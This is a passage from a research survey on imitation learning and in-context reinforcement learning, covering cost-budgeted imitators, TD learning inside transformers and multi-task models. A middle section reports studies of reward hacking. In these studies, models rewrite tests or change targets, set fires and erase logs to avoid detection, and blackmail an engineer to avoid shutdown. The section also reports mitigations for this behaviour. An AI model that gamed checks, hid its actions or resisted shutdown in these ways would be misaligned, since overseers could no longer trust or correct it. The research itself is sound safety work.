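2. While searching, it never repeats a move that had a cost.
3. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest known path on which it has never paid anything.

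In the running tasks, the teacher speeds up every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost, then drops back to the last speed that incurred none. After that, it runs as fast as its cost budget allows.

The teacher bases its decisions only on information that the imitator also receives, including the remaining budget. This avoids the problem that arises when an expert knows something the imitator doesn't, such as which box holds the prize. The imitators learned by log-loss from equal numbers of histories from a strong teacher and a weaker one, which earned about half as much once it had found what it was looking for.

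Kwon and colleagues also compared two datasets, one in which every history started with the largest budget and one in which each history's budget was chosen at random. In DarkRoom, random budgets raised the imitator's return, lowered its cost by about 0.8 per episode and reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. In PointGoal and CarGoal, they nearly doubled the success rate but also raised costs.

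If every history starts with the same budget, the record contains little to distinguish a source that adjusts its caution to its budget from one that is always equally cautious, just as a record of short tasks can't show how far ahead a planner looks. But the imitators trained on a single starting budget were also tested on starting budgets they had never seen, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity alone.

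### How often the imitators overspend

Kwon and colleagues then added a correction that is applied while the imitator acts. An extra output predicts the immediate cost c of each action. The program multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λc) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The number λ starts at zero, rises after an episode that goes over budget and falls after one that stays under it. If two actions are equally likely and their predicted costs are 2 and 0, setting λ to 1 lowers the probability of the costly action from 50% to 12%.

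The correction is a form of optimization because it gives the probabilities that penalized reward training is meant to produce when the reward is low predicted cost.

The table gives the results on new tasks. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the plain imitator and the second for the imitator with the correction. The teacher's figures are averages of its strong and weak versions. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

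| Environment | Teacher's episodes over budget | Imitator's episodes over budget | Imitator's mean cost | Imitator's final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 5% | 22.9% → 18.0% | 3.85 → 3.45 | 0.894 → 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 19% | 13.9% → 13.7% | 10.04 → 9.69 | 0.173 → 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 23% | 20.7% → 16.4% | 14.77 → 11.80 | 0.489 → 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 19% | 12.3% → 15.8% | 3.70 → 3.59 | 206.7 → 218.5 |
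| Ant | 10% | 35.6% → 18.4% | 5.55 → 4.08 | 350.9 → 286.4 |

The plain imitator exceeded the safety limit more than four times as often as its teacher in DarkRoom and more than three times as often in Ant, but somewhat less often in the other three environments. These comparisons are rough because Kwon and colleagues tested the imitator on new tasks but ran the teacher only on the training tasks. In DarkRoom and the two navigation environments, goals and hazards were mostly near the center in the training tasks and near the edges in the new ones.

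The corrected imitator had a lower mean cost than the plain one in all five environments and a lower return in four. In HalfCheetah, however, it exceeded the cost limit more often than the plain imitator, despite its lower mean cost. In Ant it exceeded the limit about half as often but by twice as much each time, so the average excess stayed the same. The correction doesn't explain the lower mean cost in Ant. The corrected imitator came from a separate training run, and its mean cost was 3.54 with λ held at zero. Letting λ adapt raised this to 4.08.

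Another of their experiments tests more directly whether restraint carries over as well as skill. The strong teacher earned more than the weak one and also broke its budget less often (in 12.3% of HalfCheetah episodes, against 25.6%). An imitator that copied both qualities should therefore improve in both respects as the share of strong histories grows. Kwon and colleagues trained imitators on different mixtures, without the correction:

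| Training histories | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah episodes over budget | Ant return | Ant episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the weak teacher | 166.4 | 17.3% | 188.7 | 27.2% |
| Three quarters from the strong teacher | 303.5 | 10.5% | 295.8 | 15.4% |
| All from the strong teacher | 462.5 | 29.8% | 419.2 | 48.0% |

Imitators of the strong teacher got more than twice the return of those trained on the weak one, but they also went over budget much more often, even though the strong teacher was more careful. This is probably because the strong teacher runs close to the speed limit, so a small copying error is enough to cross it, while a slower runner has room for mistakes. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the mixture with the fewest violations still included some weak histories, so the pattern isn't simple. In DarkRoom, the return rose by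 half while the share of episodes over budget hardly changed.

The imitators do respond to costs, which fell sharply after the first episode in both running tasks. But it is unclear whether they learned the limit or only behavior that usually respects it. The published averages combine runs with different budgets, so they don't show whether an imitator incurs lower costs when its budget is smaller. A direct test would be to run an imitator on the same task with a budget of 2 and then with a budget of 12. Another useful test would be to train an imitator on a teacher that ignores its budget, which Kwon and colleagues did not do.

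### A little cheating in the data

Reward hacking means scoring well on a flawed measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. The agent that floods the workplace to get more water into the cauldron is hacking its reward, and so is a programming model that deletes a test it can't pass.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Countdown number game in which hacks are easy to detect. The model gets one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with a test. It is supposed to fill in the blank, but it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that any answer passes. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded the model when the test passed, and separately checked its answer against the original problem.

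They first collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the cheats that passed the test made up about 1.2% of the solutions kept. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, whereas in earlier work such as *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), researchers had deliberately built datasets made up mostly of hacks.

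Models that imitated these solutions almost never cheated at first, as we would expect from a good copy. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning. Six of the eight models they tested had learned to solve the problems instead of cheating when trained without the imitation stage, but several of these six learned to cheat when they had imitated first. Two of them cheated on 80% to 90% of the problems at their peak. One reached 96% in the final test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still did not learn to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

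To check that the hacks in the data caused the cheating, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated both stages on one of the worst-affected models. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any version they tried.

The form of cheating carried over. This model nearly always rewrote the test, a trick o4-mini had used, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. The training also made cheating more common on ordinary programming problems, where these tricks don't apply. Of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 4% cheated before training and 41% did after imitation and reinforcement learning, for example by copying expected outputs into the code. For another model, the share was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

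Demonstrations can also limit cheating if they are still used during reward training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same game and demonstrations of which 10% are hacks. A model rewarded only for passing the test quickly learned to cheat. When training added a reward learned from the demonstrations, the model cheated very little and solved nearly as many problems as one rewarded for correct answers. According to the paper, this method won't always prevent hacking and depends on the demonstrations containing good behavior.

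### From minor harm to serious harm

A model might also copy cheating without copying the limits its source kept to. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a test of this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The training data paired about 750 tasks with answers that earned the highest possible reward, by cheating if necessary. The cheating did only minor harm, comparable to a bad weather forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes.

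The researchers then tested the model on tasks where cheating does serious harm and the model also has to avoid getting caught. In one of their tasks, a fire brigade's drone earns a point for every hot spot it films, and it can cheat by setting fire to pallets with a welding torch and then deleting the torch from its log. Training raised the rate of successful cheating on these tasks from 28% to 78%. A model trained only on tasks without oversight went from 23% to 50%, even though none of its training examples involved avoiding detection.

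A record of minor cheating can't show whether the source would also do serious harm for a reward. GPT-4.1 learned from such cheating to do serious harm much more often. This result may not apply widely, since the serious tasks had the same structure as the minor ones, and every prompt explained how the reward worked, which may have encouraged cheating. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini ended up less prone to serious cheating than GPT-4.1, and tasks without oversight didn't teach it to avoid detection.

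The choice of model also mattered in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, where two models were similarly able to cheat in new ways but differed in how inclined they were to do so. Researchers trained models on 371 examples covering 13 ways to cheat on programming tests, then tested them on 13 other ways. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded with about 35% of the new ones. Without this instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

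### Honest answers that teach cheating

Removing the hacks worked for Khalifa and colleagues, but it isn't always enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. Their method had three steps:

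1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They removed every answer that cheated, using a second model as a judge and also checking answers by hand. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, with the instruction deleted from the prompts.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before training. Cheating fell when the training prompts still included the instruction.

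A perfect imitator would never cheat here, because the new problems came from the same distribution as the training problems and none of the training answers involved cheating. The extra cheating must therefore be a copying error, and one reader of the study expected much longer training to eventually remove it.

The error probably comes from the reasoning that the source model wrote before its code. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. One answer included reasoning about adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, but its code was correct. The source model focused on the tests because of its instruction. The imitator never received that instruction, so it learned to reason about passing tests by default, which seems to have made cheating more likely.

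Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Several readers suggested training on the code without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning contributes to the effect.

A habit can also pass through data that show no visible sign of it. Anthropic describes experiments in which a model that favors a certain animal writes sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same original model, trained on these numbers, also comes to favor the animal more. The researchers got similar results with misaligned behavior, even after filtering out explicit references to it. This kind of transfer may have strengthened the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which learned from its own answers, but it can't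 explain the whole pattern, since the other models were affected too.

The trick also works in the opposite direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes collecting answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then training the model as if it had given those answers under prompts that permit misbehavior. This kept models from learning to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the code that grades their answers, or flatter users.

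### Good conduct and the reasons for it

Reasoning can pass on good habits as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault in older Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials, averaged over three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of very similar scenarios, collected answers in which Claude resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. After about 10,000 such examples, the rate had fallen only to 15%.

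They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as one to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. Azarbal and colleagues had done the same with an instruction to cheat. Claude resisted the temptation in both the old and new answers, but in the new ones it also explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best set of new answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

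However, much of this improvement was narrow. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Two other kinds of text carried over better. One was a set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These only loosely resemble the tests, in which Claude itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the model trained on advice did better in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how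 Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

The other kind consisted of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, it falls back on what it learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation.

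### Why restraint is harder to copy

Skill affects almost every action in a record, but a safety limit affects only the steps where the source would otherwise have crossed it. Suppose this happens on one step in a hundred, and an imitator that ignores the limit gives the forbidden action a 50% chance on those steps. This adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to its log-loss on each of them, or 0.007 per step averaged over the whole record. An imitator that makes the right move 90% of the time when its source makes it 95% of the time has an extra log-loss of 0.017 per step. Closing this small gap in skill therefore reduces the loss more than twice as much as learning the entire limit.

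More examples of the limit at work would raise the penalty for ignoring it, and the varied budgets in DarkRoom may have helped for this reason. Written reasons may also help, because they show what the source was trying to avoid and apply to cases the examples leave out. But Kutasov and colleagues' first result shows that examples of restraint can have little effect even when they are plentiful and similar to the test cases.

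Another advantage of cheating over restraint is that it earns reward. Imitation can keep a bad habit as rare as it was in the data, and reinforcement learning can then make it common. Restraint usually gives up some reward, so the same training tends to weaken it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the good effects of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmless behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating earns reward.

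Models that learn to cheat through reinforcement learning can start to misbehave in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this by first training models on documents meant to give them a protective belief. Behavioral tests suggested that the models had taken on the belief, but learning to cheat still made them misbehave more. Addressing the cheating directly in the training prompts did reduce the spread of misbehavior, as did training in environments that were harder to cheat.

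## Whether in-context improvement holds on new tasks and over long runs

An imitator that has learned a general rule for learning could keep raising its score, even on tasks unlike any in its training data, but one that only identifies which familiar task it faces stops improving once it has identified the task. Marks suspects that a simple habit explains most of the improvement, and Byrnes doubts that a model with frozen weights can reproduce a long course of learning.

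### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer could follow a real learning rule. It writes down weights that make a transformer carry out temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation.

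The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, TD learning compares the old estimate with the reward R and the estimate for the next situation s′:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s).

If δ is positive, the old estimate was too low, and the learner raises it by a fraction of δ.

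Suppose an agent goes from A to B for no reward, and then from B to the end for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If both estimates start at 0 and move by half of δ in each round, they develop as follows:

| Round | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The estimate for A doesn't move until the second round, because it depends on the estimate for B.

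In the construction of Wang and colleagues, each column of the transformer's input describes one recorded step, and one extra column describes the situation to evaluate. The network then works like this:

1. The bottom row starts with the reward from each recorded step, and with 0 in the extra column.
2. Each layer compares the situations with one another and updates the bottom row, so that every recorded step now shows its current δ.
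3. The extra column accumulates the estimated value, with its sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues prove that each layer carries out exactly one round of TD learning on all the recorded steps at once. The three rounds in the table would therefore take three layers. A 15-layer network with these weights estimated values on 300 random tasks. The weights were the same for every task, but the network's error still fell as the record got longer.

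They also tested whether training finds such weights by training a three-layer network on 4,000 random tasks, with every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction, apart from their scale. Training had optimized only for good estimates, and the same network could have represented a rival method. But TD learning did not appear when every task had the same transitions or the same description of its situations, so a network seems to need varied tasks to learn a general rule.

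There is much less theory about how training produces weights that implement TD learning. For a one-layer network, Wang and colleagues prove that once the weights are in a certain family, which includes those that implement TD learning, they stay in it as training continues, but they do not prove that training reaches that family.

Their proofs use a simplified form of attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different positions. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the result to this form. In their version, a recorded step affects the estimate for a situation more if it started from a similar situation. They prove that, with high probability,

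error after L layers ≤ (1 − c)^L × starting error + a term that shrinks like 1/√n,

where n is the number of recorded steps. A longer record reduces only the second term, so it cannot make up for missing layers.

The proof requires attention to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its weight on steps from the same situation, and c to be smaller than (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, these limits are 95% and 0.05. In the guarantee, the first term therefore shrinks by less than 5% per layer and takes at least 14 layers to halve. Real networks may do better than the guarantee, but the formula illustrates Byrnes's point that depth limits how many updates a transformer can make in one pass.

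Xie and colleagues also prove that their weights minimize a training loss in the limit of very long records and very deep networks. In experiments with three-layer networks, training produced a similar pattern of weights, which formed mostly after attention began to concentrate on matching situations.

A reinforcement learning agent has to choose actions as well as estimate values. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) addresses this with a two-layer construction for Q-learning, which estimates each action's value assuming the agent will choose the best action next. Softmax attention can only approximate the value of that best action, by averaging the values of the possible next actions with more weight on the better ones. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, this average is 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.9999 at 0.1. It reaches the true maximum only in the limit of zero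 temperature.

So a transformer can run a learning rule, and training sometimes produces one. But Wang and Xie's networks were trained with TD, not by imitation. Wang and colleagues find it less surprising that an imitator would contain a learning rule, since its training data already show one at work. That is reasonable, but an imitator may also predict those data well using something simpler than a learning rule.

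### A memory that outlasts the context

A recurrent design can avoid the limit on depth. Ma and colleagues built such a system for algorithm distillation. It works in a cycle:

1. The imitator chooses actions using its recent record, kept in full, and a short list of vectors that summarize everything before that.
2. When the recent record is full, a second transformer compresses it, together with the old summary, into a new summary of the same size.
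3. A learned gate sets how much of each number in the old summary survives.
4. The imitator keeps the last few steps in full and carries on.

The researchers first trained the compressor to produce summaries that another network could use to rebuild the record. They then trained the whole system to minimize log-loss.

The main test of memory is the interrupted bandit, where a short context made the imitator explore the arms again after a stretch of unrewarded actions. The interruption lasted 50 steps in training and up to 200 in the tests. An imitator whose context could hold a whole training record handled 50-step interruptions but did much worse with 100 or 200 steps, probably because it had learned to use records only up to the length it trained on. The imitator with compressed memory matched UCB even after 200-step interruptions, using about a sixth of the long-context imitator's computation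 per action.

This is good evidence that an imitator can retain what it has learned for longer than training required, but not that it can keep learning for longer. The game still had only 100 useful pulls, and the imitator kept up with UCB without overtaking it. The interruption was also easy to recognize, because real payouts in this bandit vary randomly and are almost never exactly zero.

The system also scored higher than ordinary algorithm distillation in Dark Room with about a fifth of the computation, and did about as well or better on simulated robot-arm tasks with 7% of the computation. Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a key limitation. Training has to send corrections back through a chain of compressions, and they limit the computation by sending them through only the most recent ones. Byrnes doubted whether training could ever find a way to store a large learner's progress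 in such a state, and storing a summary of a bandit game is a very small case of that.

Training was already fragile without the extra memory. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, explain that log-loss is a poor indicator of whether a model has started to learn in context. The ability can also fade later in training, as the network starts relying on information stored in its weights. In Dark Room, with 1,000 histories from 60 tasks, they had to try more than 400 random combinations of training settings to get the best performance from ordinary algorithm distillation.

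They added a layer that searches the record for an earlier occurrence of the last few steps and retrieves what came next. With this layer, just over 20 combinations were enough. In Dark Key-to-Door, 100 training tasks sufficed where the original method had used 2,048, and the total data fell by a factor of up to 27. Neither version could generalize from only ten Dark Room tasks. The added layer only looks things up, much like the shortcut that Marks described. Since it helps so much, these imitators probably work in small rooms largely by looking up past successes.

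### One model for hundreds of tasks

The largest experiments train a single model on many kinds of task. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) used 87 tasks from four collections, including walking robots, robot arms, pairs of robot hands and a simulated industrial plant. As in noise distillation, the training records were made by adding gradually fading noise to the actions of fully trained experts, rather than by recording real learners. The model had 300 million parameters and could read the last 8,192 steps.

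On each training task, the model at first scored well below the expert, then came close to the expert's score over repeated episodes. It also came close when the researchers changed gravity by 10% or made the surrounding fluid thicker, but it needed more episodes.

Entirely new tasks were much harder. Polubarov and colleagues describe one success and one failure from each of two task collections. The model succeeded at unlocking a door, where it reached 47% of the expert's score, and at opening a door with two hands, where it stayed at about 31%. It failed at picking an object out of a bin, where it did no better than random play, and at handling a kettle, where it did worse. They conclude that the model cannot yet handle significantly new tasks.

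The successor model is about three times as large and was trained differently. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained it on 209 tasks from ten collections and kept 46 more for testing. Like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it learned to predict the expert's actions. The researchers shuffled the recorded steps in its context and removed all information about their order. Because the model can't tell early attempts from late ones, it can't copy a course of learning and can only use the record as evidence about the task.

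This version did far better on new tasks. Given 2,500 steps of expert play, it reached 102% of the expert's score in simulated driving, 100% and 92% in two collections of control problems, and 78% in managing buildings' energy use. On new robot-arm tasks, it beat the earlier model by 63 percentage points. Its choices became less varied as it read more of the record, as we would expect if it were narrowing down which task it faced.

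The test without demonstrations is better evidence about learning by trial and error. In eight of the ten collections, the model did about as well starting from an empty record as it did with expert demonstrations. This is weak evidence of fast learning, because many of the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and on several training collections the model was near the expert's level in its first episode, which left little to learn in context. Demonstrations made a clear difference for the new robot-arm and two-handed tasks, where the model could least rely on what it had learned in training. When only the position of the goal was new, it reached 85% on robot-arm tasks without any demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues say that such models' ability to explore remains limited.

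These results favor task inference, because the model that discards the order of events generalizes better than the one trained on simulated improvement. However, it also had more data, more parameters and better labels. Neither model can work on a robot with unfamiliar sensors or controls, because each group of tasks has its own input and output networks.

### An unfamiliar partner

Changing the other agent in a task also makes the task new. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, used a two-player cooking game in which each player sees only part of the kitchen. The team earns points for correct dishes and loses them for wrong ones. The researchers recorded a PPO learner practicing with each of 80 partners, all trained by reinforcement learning, and kept the histories that showed good progress. These learners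 ended with a score of about 40. The imitators then had to cooperate with hand-written programs over 100 episodes.

The table gives the average scores. The reward-trained model learned from the same histories but with an objective that maximizes reward.

| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Reward-trained model | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners in familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
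| New partners in new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The averages combine two very different situations. The most capable partners cook and deliver dishes by themselves, so teams that included them scored about 40 in most kitchens, even when the other player moved at random. But in one wide kitchen, random play scored zero, while algorithm distillation averaged −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9. In one of the new kitchens, the most capable partner earned 17.9 points alongside random play but only 3.3 and 2.3 alongside the two imitators, which seem to have got in its way. A model that fails to adapt may do harm by continuing skilled behavior that no longer suits the situation.

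Scores stayed flat over the 100 episodes. Giving the imitators more of the record, up to 2,000 steps, did not consistently improve scores, and larger networks helped only a little. When the imitators could also see their partner's actions, their scores in the wide kitchen improved to −3.6 and −11.8, still worse than random play.

This failure counts against the idea that the imitators had copied PPO's way of learning. Each training history covered 146 episodes, so a faithful copy should have made some progress in 100. But the test was severe, because each model tested in a new kitchen had trained in only one similar kitchen, and 80 training partners is not many. Imitators in Dark Key-to-Door also played badly after training on about that many tasks. The reward-trained model did equally poorly, which suggests that imitation is not the main cause of the failure.

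### When old evidence goes out of date

A task can also change while the model is working on it. In a fixed task, a longer record gives the model more evidence. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out that after a change, the record may be out of date, but may become useful again if the old conditions return.

Suppose a player has pulled arm A 70 times for an average of 0.6 and arm B 30 times for an average of 0.4, and arm A then stops giving rewards. A player who always chooses the arm with the higher average would pull A 36 more times before switching to B. A model that reads only the last 20 pulls would have none of A's good results left in its context after 20. The short context, a handicap in the interrupted bandit, is an advantage here, and a memory that faithfully preserves old results could delay the switch to B. Ma and colleagues interrupted their bandits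 but did not change the rewards, so their test does not show how well the compressed memory would work after such a change.

The survey argues that good scores on new tasks don't prove that a model adapts to change. It proposes measuring how quickly a model recovers after a change, how much outdated records harm its performance, and whether it can reuse old experience when earlier conditions return. These tests would also help distinguish a model that applies a learning rule from one that infers which task it faces. Once the second kind of model has settled on a task from its training family, it may be unable to detect that the task has changed.

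### How hard these models optimize as they run

A rough measure of optimization at run time is how far the record shifts a model from its initial behavior. If the model is at first equally likely to head for any of the 81 squares in Dark Room and later always goes to the correct one, the record has supplied log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits of selection. Finding the correct pair of key and door squares among the 6,561 in Dark Key-to-Door takes about 12.7 bits.

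These amounts are small, and they stop growing once the model knows where the key and door are. The record then contains nothing more for it to learn, and further practice doesn't lead it to invent a new kind of behavior. The large models behave similarly. *Vintix* approached its experts on training tasks, and Polubarov and colleagues leave improvement beyond those experts to future work. The best result for *Vintix II* on new tasks was 2% above the expert. Imitators of noisy sources have clearly outscored those sources, as in the noise-distillation experiments, but the data contained a fully trained expert's moves mixed with noise.

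A few bits of optimization can still matter a great deal if one of the available behaviors is bad. In the ten-plan example, going from a 1% chance of the extreme plan to certainty takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, about as much as finding the goal in Dark Room. That is enough for an imitator that has learned to seek the highest score to settle on the extreme plan, provided it tries the plan once and the record includes the plan's high score.

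### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Language models have a much larger range of behaviors to choose from. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) proposes that they, too, can do reinforcement learning in context. Its method prompts a model over several rounds and gives it only numerical rewards as feedback, according to *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Chandra, 2026).

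Li and colleagues studied how much of the history such a model needs. In ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, a language model scored 95.50 on average with a full window of past attempts in its prompt. When a small program removed the attempts that seemed least useful and shortened repeated text, the model scored 96.06 with 52% fewer tokens. In simulated driving, the same approach used about a quarter fewer tokens and performed similarly. Much of a long history is therefore redundant, but high scores alone don't show how much the model learns from the rewards. Repeating the runs with the rewards deleted or shuffled would make that clearer.

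Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about imitation, because most current language models have also been trained with rewards, which may have taught them to try again and look for higher scores.

A transformer could respond to rewards in its prompt through a fairly simple mechanism. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) constructs attention weights that make each earlier example's influence depend on its reward. This influence is proportional to the reward in simplified attention and grows exponentially with it in softmax attention.

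The difference is large in the ten-plan example. Suppose the prompt contains 20 earlier attempts, of which 19 scored 5 and one, the extreme plan, scored 10. Under the proportional rule, the extreme plan gets 10/105, or about 10%, of the total influence. Under the exponential rule with a temperature of 1, it gets

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 19e⁵) ≈ 89%.

This is a construction, and trained language models may handle rewards differently. It does indicate where the pressure would come from and what would limit it. The mechanism can only favor attempts already in the prompt. If a cautious model makes 20 independent attempts, there is an 82% chance that none of them is the extreme plan, in which case the mechanism can't favor it.
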